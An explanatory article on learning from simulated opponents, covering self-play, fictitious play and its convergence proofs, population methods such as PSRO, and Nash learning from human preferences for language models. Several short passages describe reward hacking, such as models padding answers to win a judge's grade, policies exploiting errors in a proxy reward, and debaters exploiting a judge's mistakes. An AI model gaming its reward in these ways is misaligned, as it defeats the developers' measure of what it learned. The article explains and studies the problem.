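# Learning from simulated opponents, from board games to open-ended dialogue

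## What it means to learn from a simulated opponent

Self-play means training a computer program with current or past copies of itself as opponents or partners. It is one of several methods that use simulated opponents, which are trained or scripted programs that take the other side of a game or conversation in place of a person. The idea goes back to the 1950s, when the engineer Arthur Samuel had a checkers program play against itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, credit self-play with strategies that surpass human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. More recently, researchers have applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They hope a model can get better at bargaining, arguing or helping someone by talking with simulated partners, although most conversations, unlike these games, have no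 winner.

### Policies, rewards and equilibria

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The training procedure then adjusts the agent so that actions with high reward become more likely. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; in current systems, a neural network computes it. An episode is one complete run, such as a game of checkers, and the goal of training is to maximize the average total reward per episode.

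Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of all this. One throw is an episode, a policy is three probabilities, and the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Suppose the opponent throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A learner that starts by throwing at random will find over many rounds that paper scores highest, since it wins half the throws and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25. Always throwing paper is therefore the best response to this opponent, meaning the policy that scores highest against it, but it loses whenever an opponent throws scissors. If both players throw each shape a third of the time, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing policy alone. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025).

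Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can win from a policy beyond what equilibrium play concedes. Equilibrium play concedes nothing in rock-paper-scissors, so the rock-heavy policy has an exploitability of 0.25. For a pair of policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ in a two-player game, Murphy averages over the two seats:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\frac{B_1(\pi_2)+B_2(\pi_1)}{2}$$

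Here $B_1(\pi_2)$ is the highest average reward that any policy in the first seat could earn against $\pi_2$, and $B_2(\pi_1)$ is the highest that any policy in the second seat could earn against $\pi_1$. If both players use the rock-heavy policy, each term is 0.25 and the result is again 0.25. The result is zero exactly when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. Computing it requires finding a best response to each policy, which is hard in a large game.

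The formula assumes a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a cooperative game, the players share one reward. In a mixed-motive game, their interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In Zhang and colleagues' version, two prisoners who both lie serve 2 years each, and two who both confess serve 7 each. If only one confesses, that one serves 1 year and the other serves 8. Confessing shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to confess, and each then serves five years more than if both had lied. Low exploitability is therefore a good measure of strong play in a two-player zero-sum game but a much weaker one elsewhere. A mixed-motive game can also have several equilibria with different payoffs, and players who have settled on different equilibria may do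 badly together.

### Samuel's checkers program

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as each side's piece count and freedom to move. The program learned by changing the weights and swapping features in and out. Samuel first had one learner play both sides, without much success. He then split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark. After three black marks, the program set the weight of Alpha's leading feature to zero, a deliberately drastic change meant to redirect its learning.

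Alpha won 16 of the first 28 games and lost 12, and its progress was erratic. Samuel found that this was partly because Alpha often overrated positions that had turned out well only because Beta blundered. He made the corrections smaller when a position turned out better than predicted, and let Beta copy Alpha only after a majority of wins. Over the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel warned that the two series were not strictly comparable, in part because a programming error had stopped Beta from updating during some of the second. Since wins over Beta showed only that Alpha had improved on a recent version of itself, Samuel also tested the program on people and on published games. He concluded that 8 to 10 hours of machine play were enough for a program to overtake the person who wrote it. In a follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers.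 II*, he reported a much stronger program that still could not outplay checkers masters.

Samuel fixed by hand the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good, rather than leaving the program to learn it. He noted that with the rule's sign reversed, the program would learn to play "give-away" checkers better and better. A footnote gives another reason for fixing the rule. The program learned by making its score for the current position match the score it got by looking ahead, and a score based only on a feature that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, would match perfectly but be useless. This is an early description of what researchers now call reward hacking, which is raising the measured reward without doing better at what it was meant to measure.

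### Four kinds of simulated opponent

A learner that trains against a current copy of itself has an evenly matched opponent, because the copy improves whenever the learner does. But the opponent is part of the learner's environment, so that environment changes with every update. In rock-paper-scissors, the learner learns to play paper against a copy that favours rock, then scissors against a copy that favours paper, and then rock again. The copy also shares the learner's gaps, so the learner gets no practice against moves it never makes itself.

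A population is a stored set of different policies, often earlier versions of the learner. In Zhang and colleagues' general scheme, each round trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the set, adds it to the set, measures how the stored policies perform, and updates how often each one is drawn. Old opponents can still be drawn, which helps prevent the circling just described. Fictitious play, in which each player plays the best response to the average of the other's past play, uses the same idea.

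A fixed opponent model stays the same throughout training, which makes the learner's progress easy to measure. But training pushes the learner towards a best response to that particular opponent, including its quirks, and once the learner wins nearly every episode, it has little left to learn from it.

User simulators play the human side of a conversation, such as a customer, patient or student. The simulator and the system being trained have different roles, and developers care more about how closely the simulator resembles a person than about how strong it is. The simulator may also keep learning. In *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026), a dialogue system trained against a simulated user whose policy kept changing, and the system's success rate and reward rose from round to round. This shows that the system adapted to that simulated user, but how well it would do with a person depends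 on how closely the simulator resembles one.

### How developers train a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a pretrained model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" produced the right name and then a jumble of web text. A model with further training gave the name and the dates of office, then stopped.

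Lambert divides this further training into three methods. In instruction fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers. In preference fine-tuning, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The newest method uses verifiable rewards, which a rule or program computes by checking whether a mathematical answer matches the known result or whether code passes its tests.

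For tasks without such a check, developers often use a judge model, a language model that scores or compares outputs. *SCOPE* (2026) combines a judge model with self-play. A Challenger writes tasks based on documents, a Solver that started from the same base model answers them, and the judge grades the answers against rubrics. The Solver's reward shrinks once an answer passes a certain length, because a model can otherwise get a better grade by padding its answers.

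In the usual preference training, as Lambert describes it, an episode consists of one prompt and one reply, the reward covers the whole reply, and the reply has no influence on the next prompt. The model therefore has no opponent. A simulated partner adds a next turn that responds to the model's reply, and may also ease a shortage of prompts. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) observes that in games a simulator can place an agent in any position, whereas language models depend on prompts that mostly come from people, and both the number and the difficulty of those prompts limit what a model can learn.

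All these rewards except the strictest checks are stand-ins. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the point formally: there is a true reward that the developer cares about but cannot observe, and training maximises a proxy. Pushed hard enough, a policy may find the proxy's errors. The common safeguard is a penalty for straying from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the objective as

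$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ a reply, $r$ the reward, $\pi_\theta$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the policy's own replies of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. In practice the penalty accumulates token by token. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference gave it 0.1, choosing that token costs $\beta\log 5$, or about $1.6\beta$. Single tokens can have a negative cost, but the average divergence is never below zero. A large $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point and a small one lets it chase reward.

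The KL penalty measures only how far the trained model has moved from the reference model, so it penalizes a useful new habit as much as a way of cheating that moves the model equally far. Some recent training runs don't use the penalty.

### A board game and a conversation

Samuel chose a game partly because it had a definite goal and definite, known rules, and he noted that many economically important problems lack such rules. A board game provides four things for self-play that conversations provide unevenly: defined legal moves, an end, a score that both sides accept, and an opponent of matching strength. That opponent can be a copy of the learner because both sides need the same skill. DeepMind's AlphaZero could learn chess and Go from self-play because the rules and the copy provided all four without further human judgement.

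| | Legal moves | End | Score | Partner of matching strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board game | The rules list them | The rules fix it | Win, loss or draw | A copy of the learner |
| Negotiation | Any sentence, though offers can follow a set form | A deal, a walk-out or a deadline | Each side values the deal separately | A copy can bargain, but it shares the learner's habits |
| Debate | Any argument, true or false | An agreed number of turns | A judge's verdict | A copy, though one side may have the better case |
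| Tutoring session | Any explanation, question or exercise | The time runs out or the student passes a test | What the student learns and retains | A learner who lacks the knowledge, which a copy does not |
| Chat | Any sentence | The person leaves, satisfied or not | None, unless someone supplies a rating | A person with purposes of their own |

Negotiation is the closest to a game, because an experimenter can give each side a private price list and compute each side's gain from the final deal. But the gains need not sum to zero, so guarantees that depend on a zero-sum score do not automatically apply. Debate is still a contest, but it has no neutral scorekeeper, because a judge can be wrong and a debater can learn to exploit the errors. Tutoring calls for a partner rather than an opponent, one who makes the mistakes that students make and whose learning can serve as the score. A chat provides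 the least basis for a score. Even its ending is ambiguous, since people leave both when they have what they wanted and when they give up.

Dialogue has no fixed list of moves, and *SPADE* (2026) names this open-endedness as one obstacle to self-play with language models. It also names sparse rewards, which make it hard to tell which sentence in a long exchange mattered.

Researchers can supply the missing parts by inventing rules. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) trains models on Don't Say It, a conversational game in which each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. Whoever says their own word first loses, and if neither has done so by the turn limit, the game is a draw. This is a win condition, a rule that ends an episode and determines the winner without anyone's judgement. Players can otherwise say what they like, but the reward depends only on the secret words, so a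 model could become very good at this game without getting any better at explaining or reassuring.

*Self-Play By Analogy*, a forum post, argues that a group of isolated chess players would converge on much the same chess as everyone else, because losing weeds out bad strategies, whereas a group of isolated speakers would develop a dialect. By the same reasoning, a model that talks to itself should drift away from its users' language. The post relies on analogy rather than measurement, and it leaves out the reference policy, which ties the model to human text as long as the KL penalty applies. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) reaches a similar view from published experiments, in which agents in simple games communicated effectively in codes unlike human language, and people playing a language game adapted to it and stopped using standard language.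 The paper expects even the language of a model pretrained on human text to deteriorate under prolonged self-play alone, but it does not test this.

Several kinds of evidence help show how much of the method carries over from board games to conversation. Proofs establish what training reaches under stated conditions, and results in games show what it has reached in practice. Testing a system with unfamiliar players reveals habits that work only with copies of itself. For language models, the evidence includes audits of what a reward actually teaches and controlled training experiments, some using rules to determine the winner and others using a judge model. Studies with real people are the rarest, but they are the most direct check on a system meant to talk with people.

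## What is proved for games with a winner

### Fictitious play

The simplest learning method with a proof behind it is fictitious play, which George W. Brown described in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and published in 1951. Two players play the same game over and over. Each counts the opponent's past moves, treats the frequencies as the opponent's policy and plays a best response to it. If $b_1,\dots,b_t$ are the opponent's moves so far and $u(a,b)$ is the reward for playing $a$ against $b$, the player's next move is

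$$a_{t+1}=\arg\max_a\ \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}u(a,b_s)$$

The first move is arbitrary, and the players need a rule for breaking ties between moves. The procedure produces each player's average policy, which is how often that player chose each move over the whole run. In Brown's version the players updated in turn (Berger, 2007, *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*), but in nearly all later work, and in the example below, they update at the same time.

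Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors both start with rock, then always play the best reply to the other's past moves, breaking ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. They see the same history, so they always make the same move. Paper is the best reply to one rock, and both play it three times. The history is then one rock and three papers, against which scissors would have won three rounds and lost one, so both switch to scissors. Each run of one move lasts two rounds longer than the run before.

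| Rounds played | Latest run | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Gain per round from the best reply to the average | Gain per round from the best reply to the latest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock, 1 round | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Paper, 3 rounds | 1, 3, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 9 | Scissors, 5 rounds | 1, 3, 5 | 2/9 | 1 |
| 16 | Rock, 7 rounds | 8, 3, 5 | 3/16 | 1 |
| 25 | Paper, 9 rounds | 8, 12, 5 | 4/25 | 1 |

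The fourth column is the exploitability of the average policy, which shrinks towards zero. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives formulas for the whole sequence. After 900 rounds, each player has thrown rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times, and the best reply to that mixture gains only about 0.02 per round. But each player has also just thrown scissors 59 times in a row, and an opponent who played rock would have won all 59 rounds.

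The average policy converges to the equilibrium, while the latest policy cycles forever. The proofs below are about the average, so they don't guarantee anything about the final network if someone trains by repeated best responses and keeps only that network.

### Robinson's theorem and the question of speed

Von Neumann proved in his 1928 minimax theorem that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, an average reward that the first player can guarantee whatever the second does, and that the second can prevent the first from exceeding. The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that fictitious play finds the value of any such game. The guarantee from each player's average policy converges to the value regardless of the opening moves, how the players break ties, and whether they move in turn or together.

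Robinson's proof works by induction on the size of the game. Define the total gap as the combined amount that the two players' best replies to each other's histories would have earned. The theorem amounts to showing that the total gap divided by the number of rounds goes to zero. Robinson splits the play into long blocks. If some move is never a best response during a block, the players are in effect playing a smaller game without that move. The theorem already holds for smaller games, so the total gap grows very little during the block. If every move is a best response at some point in the block, the running scores of all the moves must be close together at the end, because no score can change in one round by more than the game's largest payoff. The total gap is then at most a fixed multiple of the block's length. In both cases, the total gap eventually falls below any chosen fraction of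 the number of rounds played.

The theorem leaves open how long this takes. Researchers usually measure progress by the duality gap, which is twice the exploitability defined earlier. According to *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014), Robinson's argument implies that with $m$ moves for one player and $n$ for the other, the gap after $t$ rounds is at most a constant times $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. With ten moves each, shrinking the gap tenfold could take $10^{18}$ times as many rounds under this bound. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap always shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/2}$, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes only a hundred times as many rounds.

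Karlin's conjecture is false, but finding a counterexample took more than fifty years. Daskalakis and Pan used a game in which each player picks a number from 1 to $n$ and the second pays the first if the numbers match. If the players break ties in the least helpful way, the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/n}$. The conjecture remained open for players with a fixed tie-breaking rule, and a 2021 proof confirmed it for this game. Wang then built a game with ten moves per player in which no ties occur after the first round and the gap still shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$. The game contains three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play moves from one copy to the next, and play in each copy undoes some of the progress made in the others.

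In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) construct a game for every whole number $k \geq 2$ in which each player has $(k+1)^2-5$ moves and the gap shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$, again with no ties after the first move. At $k=4$ each player has 20 moves, and shrinking the gap tenfold takes about ten thousand times as many rounds. So no single exponent works for all games. Their construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly adds moves that restore the scores needed for another long stretch of the smaller game. They checked the result in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. It remains open whether fixed tie-breaking can produce games as slow as Robinson's bound allows, and which properties of a game ensure Karlin's rate.

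Mathematicians designed these worst cases to be slow. In preliminary simulations on random games, Daskalakis and Pan saw roughly the speed that Karlin predicted. Changing the algorithm can also speed up convergence. Ordinary fictitious play gives the newest move a weight of $1/(t+1)$ in the average. In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) instead choose the weight that reduces the gap most, with a small minimum weight so that the procedure doesn't get stuck at ties. They prove that the gap then shrinks as $1/t$, with a constant that depends on the game.

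### Shapley's counterexample

Robinson's theorem needs the zero-sum condition. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that fictitious play can fail to converge in a game with just three moves per player if the players' interests partly coincide. In a version of his game, the first player picks a row and the second picks a column, and each cell lists the first player's reward, then the second's.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
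|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Middle** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each option a third of the time. If they start at Top and Centre, the second player prefers Right against Top, so play moves to Top and Right. The first player then prefers Middle, the second then prefers Left, and play continues around the six cells that contain rewards. If ties go to the option that comes first in the table, the first six runs last 1, 3, 8, 22, 57 and 146 rounds.

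In rock-paper-scissors the runs also lengthen, but by only two rounds each time, so the latest run makes up a shrinking share of the history. Here each run is more than twice as long as the one before. The sixth run alone makes up about 62 per cent of all play up to that point, and every later run also moves the averages a long way towards the choices made in it, so they never settle. Together the players still score more than they would at the equilibrium. They share three points in every round, whereas at the equilibrium they would share two on average, because a third of the time they would land on a cell that pays nothing.

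Fictitious play also fails to converge in games other than Shapley's. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* proves that outside zero-sum games, fictitious play in general cannot converge in a cyclic pattern to an equilibrium in which both players randomize among more than two moves.

### Fictitious self-play and its neural version

Brown's procedure treats a game as one simultaneous choice. In poker, a "move" would then be a complete plan for every hand and every sequence of bets, and there are too many such plans to list. In 2015, Johannes Heinrich, Marc Lanctot and David Silver adapted the method to games with many steps as fictitious self-play. It replaces the exact best response with one learned by reinforcement learning, and the count of past moves with a model trained to imitate them.

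Averaging takes some care in a game with several steps. Suppose a player has used two policies equally often. The first reaches a certain late decision in 90 per cent of games and always folds there. The second reaches it in 10 per cent of games and always calls. A simple average of the two would call half the time at that decision, but the player's actual record there is nine folds for every call. For two policies with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the correct average gives action $a$ in situation $s$ a probability proportional to

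$$\lambda_1x_1(s)\pi_1(s,a)+\lambda_2x_2(s)\pi_2(s,a)$$

where $x_i(s)$ is the probability that the player's own choices under policy $\pi_i$ lead to $s$. Sampling whole games and recording what the player did produces these weights automatically.

Neural fictitious self-play, which Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, introduced, does this with two networks and two memories for each agent. One network learns a best response to the other agents. The other learns the agent's own average policy. Training repeats the following steps:

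1. At the start of a game, the agent picks the network that will play it. In the experiments it picked the best-response network with probability 0.1 and the average-policy network otherwise.
2. It stores every step of the game, with the action, the reward and the situation that followed, in a first memory that keeps only recent experience.
3. If the best-response network is playing, the agent also stores each situation and action in a second memory, which keeps a random sample from the whole of training.
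4. It trains the best-response network on the first memory by reinforcement learning, and the average-policy network on the second by imitation.

Since the opponents mostly play their average policies, the best-response network learns to beat those averages, as fictitious play requires. It also has to play 10 per cent of the games itself, because otherwise the second network would have nothing new to imitate.

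Heinrich and Silver tested the method on Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. Exploitability fell to 0.06, a level that an exact version of fictitious play typically reaches after about 1,000 passes through the full game. Training diverged when the second memory held only recent actions, which fits the theory, because the average has to cover the whole history. They also trained agents with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method, against one another. The final DQN policy was highly exploitable, and so was its average over time, which suggests that averaging a finished run is not enough. Heinrich and Silver attribute this to DQN agents always playing their latest policy and so seeing a narrow range of situations, whereas agents that mostly play their slowly changing averages give each other steadier and more varied experience.

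They also trained the method on two-player Limit Texas Hold'em, a full-sized poker game. The resulting program lost to the three best programs from a 2014 computer poker competition by between 14 and 52 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand. A player who folded every hand would lose 750 thousandths. This is a good result for a program that started with no built-in poker knowledge, but matches against three opponents do not show how much a best response could win. The Leduc experiment measured that, but in a far smaller game.

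The same paper helps explain why training against the latest copy can work in chess and Go. In a finite two-player zero-sum game where both sides see everything, exact best responses to the latest policy converge to an equilibrium. In games with hidden cards they generally don't, because good play has to be unpredictable and a player can best respond to a fixed opponent without being unpredictable.

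### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past move a fixed share of the average, including poor moves from the start of training. The double oracle algorithm, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published in 2003, recalculates the shares in each round. An oracle is any procedure that returns a best response. Each player starts with a short list of allowed moves, and the algorithm solves the game restricted to those lists. It then searches the full set of moves for each player's best response to the other's equilibrium policy and adds that response to the player's list. It stops when neither best response improves on what the player already gets.

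The algorithm solves rock-paper-scissors in three rounds. If both lists start with only rock, both players play rock and the best response is paper. With rock and paper on the lists, both play paper, because it beats rock, and the best response is scissors. With all three on the lists, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, no response gains anything, and the algorithm stops with an exact answer. Fictitious play needs about 4,400 rounds to reduce exploitability to 0.01.

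Double oracle provably finds an equilibrium in a finite game. Every round either adds a new move or ends the procedure, and there are only finitely many moves to add. When the procedure ends, neither player can gain by switching to any move in the full game, which is the definition of an equilibrium. In the worst case it has to add every move before it ends, so it saves effort only when an equilibrium needs few of them.

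*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which apply the same idea to trained policies. Each "move" is now a complete policy, usually a neural network, and the list of moves is called the population. The algorithm plays every policy against every other many times and records the average results in a table. It treats the table as a small game and computes a probability for each policy. Then it trains a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those probabilities, adds it to the population and repeats.

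The rule for turning the table into probabilities determines the training method. Putting all the probability on the newest policy gives self-play against the latest copy. Equal probabilities give something close to fictitious play, and the table's equilibrium gives double oracle. Training produces a population of policies with a probability for each, so a player who uses the result draws a policy at random with those probabilities before each game.

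PSRO loses the exact guarantee because its oracle is a training run. If the new policy fails to beat the population, the population may be at an equilibrium, or the training may have failed to find a weakness. The method also takes a lot of compute, because each round needs a full training run and a population of 100 policies has 4,950 pairings to test.

### Cyclic strength

In some games, beating a strong player is good evidence of being strong, and in others it is not. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues made the difference precise in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019). They split the results between policies into a transitive part and a cyclic part. The transitive part gives each policy a single strength, its average reward against all the others, and predicts each match from the difference in strengths. The cyclic part is whatever remains. Take three policies with these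 average rewards for the row policy:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| **B** | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| **C** | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.2 |

The averages predict that A beats C by 0.4. In fact C beats A by 0.1, so the cyclic part of that match is 0.5 in C's favour. A single number for each policy, such as the Elo rating used in chess, cannot represent this. (People's preferences between written answers can form the same kind of cycle.)

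A developer who kept only the policy with the best average would keep A and throw away C. In this table's equilibrium, A and C each have a probability of 7/15, and B has 1/15. C has the worst average of the three, but the mixture must include C because it is the only policy that beats A. Self-play against the latest copy also cycles here, from B to A to C and back to B, while the learner's win rate looks excellent throughout.

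A population prevents this, because a policy trained against A, B and C together cannot succeed by beating only one of them. To make populations more varied, Balduzzi and colleagues designed a variant of PSRO in which each policy with weight in the equilibrium trains only against opponents it already beats or ties with, which develops its particular strengths. DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar trained in a league of varied opponents, and Markakis and Santorinaios list fictitious self-play among its components.

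How large a population needs to be depends on how many cycles a game contains. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues pictured a game as a spinning top whose height is transitive strength and whose width is the amount of cycling among policies of that strength. The top and bottom are narrow because there are few ways to play almost perfectly and few ways to lose as badly as possible. Many styles exist at middling strength, each with its own counter, so the middle is wide. The researchers compared policies of different strengths in nine games and found evidence for this shape.

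They also proved that long games must contain very large cycles. Suppose each player can pass $n$ bits of information to the other through early moves, before those moves have ruled out either a win or a loss. Then, for any pattern of wins and losses among $2^n$ policies, the game has a set of policies that produces it. The policies identify themselves by their opening moves and then win or lose as the pattern requires. With ten bits, there are 1,024 policies, which could all lie on one cycle. Such policies are artificial, but they show that the rules of a game like Go don't prevent cycles. The spinning-top picture suggests that a population has to be large enough to cover the styles at the learner's current level. A smaller population should be enough near the top, so a learner that starts by imitating strong human players may skip the levels with the most styles.

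### Where the guarantees stop

Robinson's theorem fails with more than two players. A counterexample with three adds a player to Shapley's game who has only one move and whose reward is minus the total of the other two players' rewards. The three rewards now sum to zero, but the first two players face the same choices as before and cycle in the same way.

Equilibrium play also guarantees less in a game with three players. In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy from any equilibrium guarantees a player at least the game's value. But suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them one point. Everyone choosing heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing tails. A player who learned the heads equilibrium and meets two players who learned the tails equilibrium will lose two points every round.

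Even when fictitious play converges in a mixed-motive game, the outcome may be bad for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players confess in every round from the second onwards, although both would be better off if both lied.

**Cooperation with several equally good conventions.** Two people want to meet at one of two cafés but start at different ones. In Berger's example of such a game, each goes where the other just was, so they miss each other again. If they update in turn, as in Brown's original version, one moves and the other stays, so they meet. Berger proves that updating in turn leads to a stable outcome in a large class of games, including many coordination games. Foster and Young's *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* gives examples in which fictitious play never settles, and shows that players do better if they eventually forget old moves and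 occasionally make random ones. In Leduc Hold'em, by contrast, keeping only recent actions in the second memory made training diverge.

Even when two partners settle on a convention, these proofs don't establish which one it will be. If there are ten equally good conventions and separately trained pairs each pick one at random, members of different pairs will fail to coordinate nine times out of ten, although each pair performs perfectly in training. There is no guarantee for unfamiliar partners equivalent to the zero-sum guarantee, which covers every possible opponent.

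**Approximate best responses.** A version of Robinson's theorem covers players whose best responses are slightly wrong, provided the errors shrink to zero over time. Neural networks come with no guarantee that their errors will do so. Heinrich and Silver added random errors of a constant size to the best responses in exact fictitious play. Larger errors gave worse results, but play remained stable and kept improving at every level of error they tried. That is reassuring for small poker games, where developers can compute an exact best response to check the policy. In a larger game, they have to train an opponent to look for weaknesses, and its winnings give only a lower bound on how exploitable the policy is.

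This is perhaps the most serious limit for language models. Suppose two models hold a debate with a maximum length, and a fixed judge declares one of them the winner. This is a finite two-player zero-sum game, so Robinson's theorem applies. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write $10^{50}$ replies of only ten tokens. No one can compute a best response over that many replies, and reinforcement learning mostly tries those to which the model already assigns high probability.

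## What is proved when the score is a preference

Ordinary dialogue has no built-in winner, but comparing answers can supply one. Two copies of a model answer the same prompt, a rater chooses between the answers, and the copy that wrote the chosen answer wins. Nobody has to define in advance what makes advice or a summary good. The rater can be a person or, more often during training, a preference model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would choose.

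Let $\mathcal{P}(y\succ y'\mid x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ for prompt $x$. The two answers' chances of winning add up to 1, so subtracting 1/2 from each makes the game zero-sum. For a finite set of answers, von Neumann's theorem then guarantees an equilibrium, and Robinson's theorem guarantees that fictitious play approaches it. Neither theorem requires people to agree with one another.

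### Three raters and no consistent score

The usual reward model gives each answer a single number $r$. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

$$\mathcal{P}(y\succ y'\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another should therefore win 73 per cent of comparisons. The formula also forces preferences into a ranking, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must usually beat C.

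A group's preferences need not form a ranking, even if each member's do. Suppose three raters rank three answers, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No score can match these majorities, because it would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so they predict an even split in every comparison.

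This is rock-paper-scissors with smaller margins. A model that always answers A loses two-thirds of its comparisons with a model that always answers C. At equilibrium, the model gives each answer a third of the time, and no answer wins more than half of its comparisons with that mixture.

Small changes in the group can also have large effects on a reward-trained model. Suppose the three rankings belong to large groups, with 34 per cent of people in the first and 33 per cent in each of the others. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair puts A very slightly ahead. Without a KL penalty, the trained model then always gives A, although 66 per cent of people prefer C to A. If the second group had the 34 per cent instead, the model would always give B. The equilibrium barely changes, and in the first case it gives A, B and C probabilities of 34, 32 and 34 per cent. Munos,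 Valko and colleagues make the same argument with a similar population in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

It is less clear how often such cycles occur in practice. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a Bradley–Terry model almost never fits if people's rankings are random. Real rankings are not random, since nearly everyone puts a relevant answer above gibberish, so developers can't use the theorem to work out how many of their prompts have cycles.

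### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues train a preference model in place of a reward model and look for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a person prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$, averaged over prompts. Since any policy ties with itself, the highest win probability a policy can guarantee against every opponent is exactly 1/2. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) traces the idea to 1965 work on voting, and voting theorists call the solution a maximal lottery.

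A preference model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from, so the method also penalizes both players for straying from a reference policy $\mu$:

$$\mathcal{P}_\tau(\pi\succ\pi')=\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\mu)$$

The penalized game has exactly one equilibrium. The Nash-MD algorithm approaches it by repeating two steps, with a learning rate $\eta$:

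$$\pi_t^{\mu}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}$$

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t^{\mu}(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,\mathcal{P}(y\succ\pi_t^{\mu})\big)$$

The first step blends the current policy with the reference to make an opponent. The second starts from that blend and raises the probability of answers that do well against it. In the three-rater example, with a uniform reference, $\eta=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, a policy that answers A 60 per cent of the time and B and C 20 per cent each gives a blend of about 57, 21 and 21 per cent. C wins 56 per cent of comparisons with the blend, A wins 50 and B wins 44, so the second step changes the probabilities to about 57, 20 and 23 per cent. C gains because it beats A, which the policy overuses.

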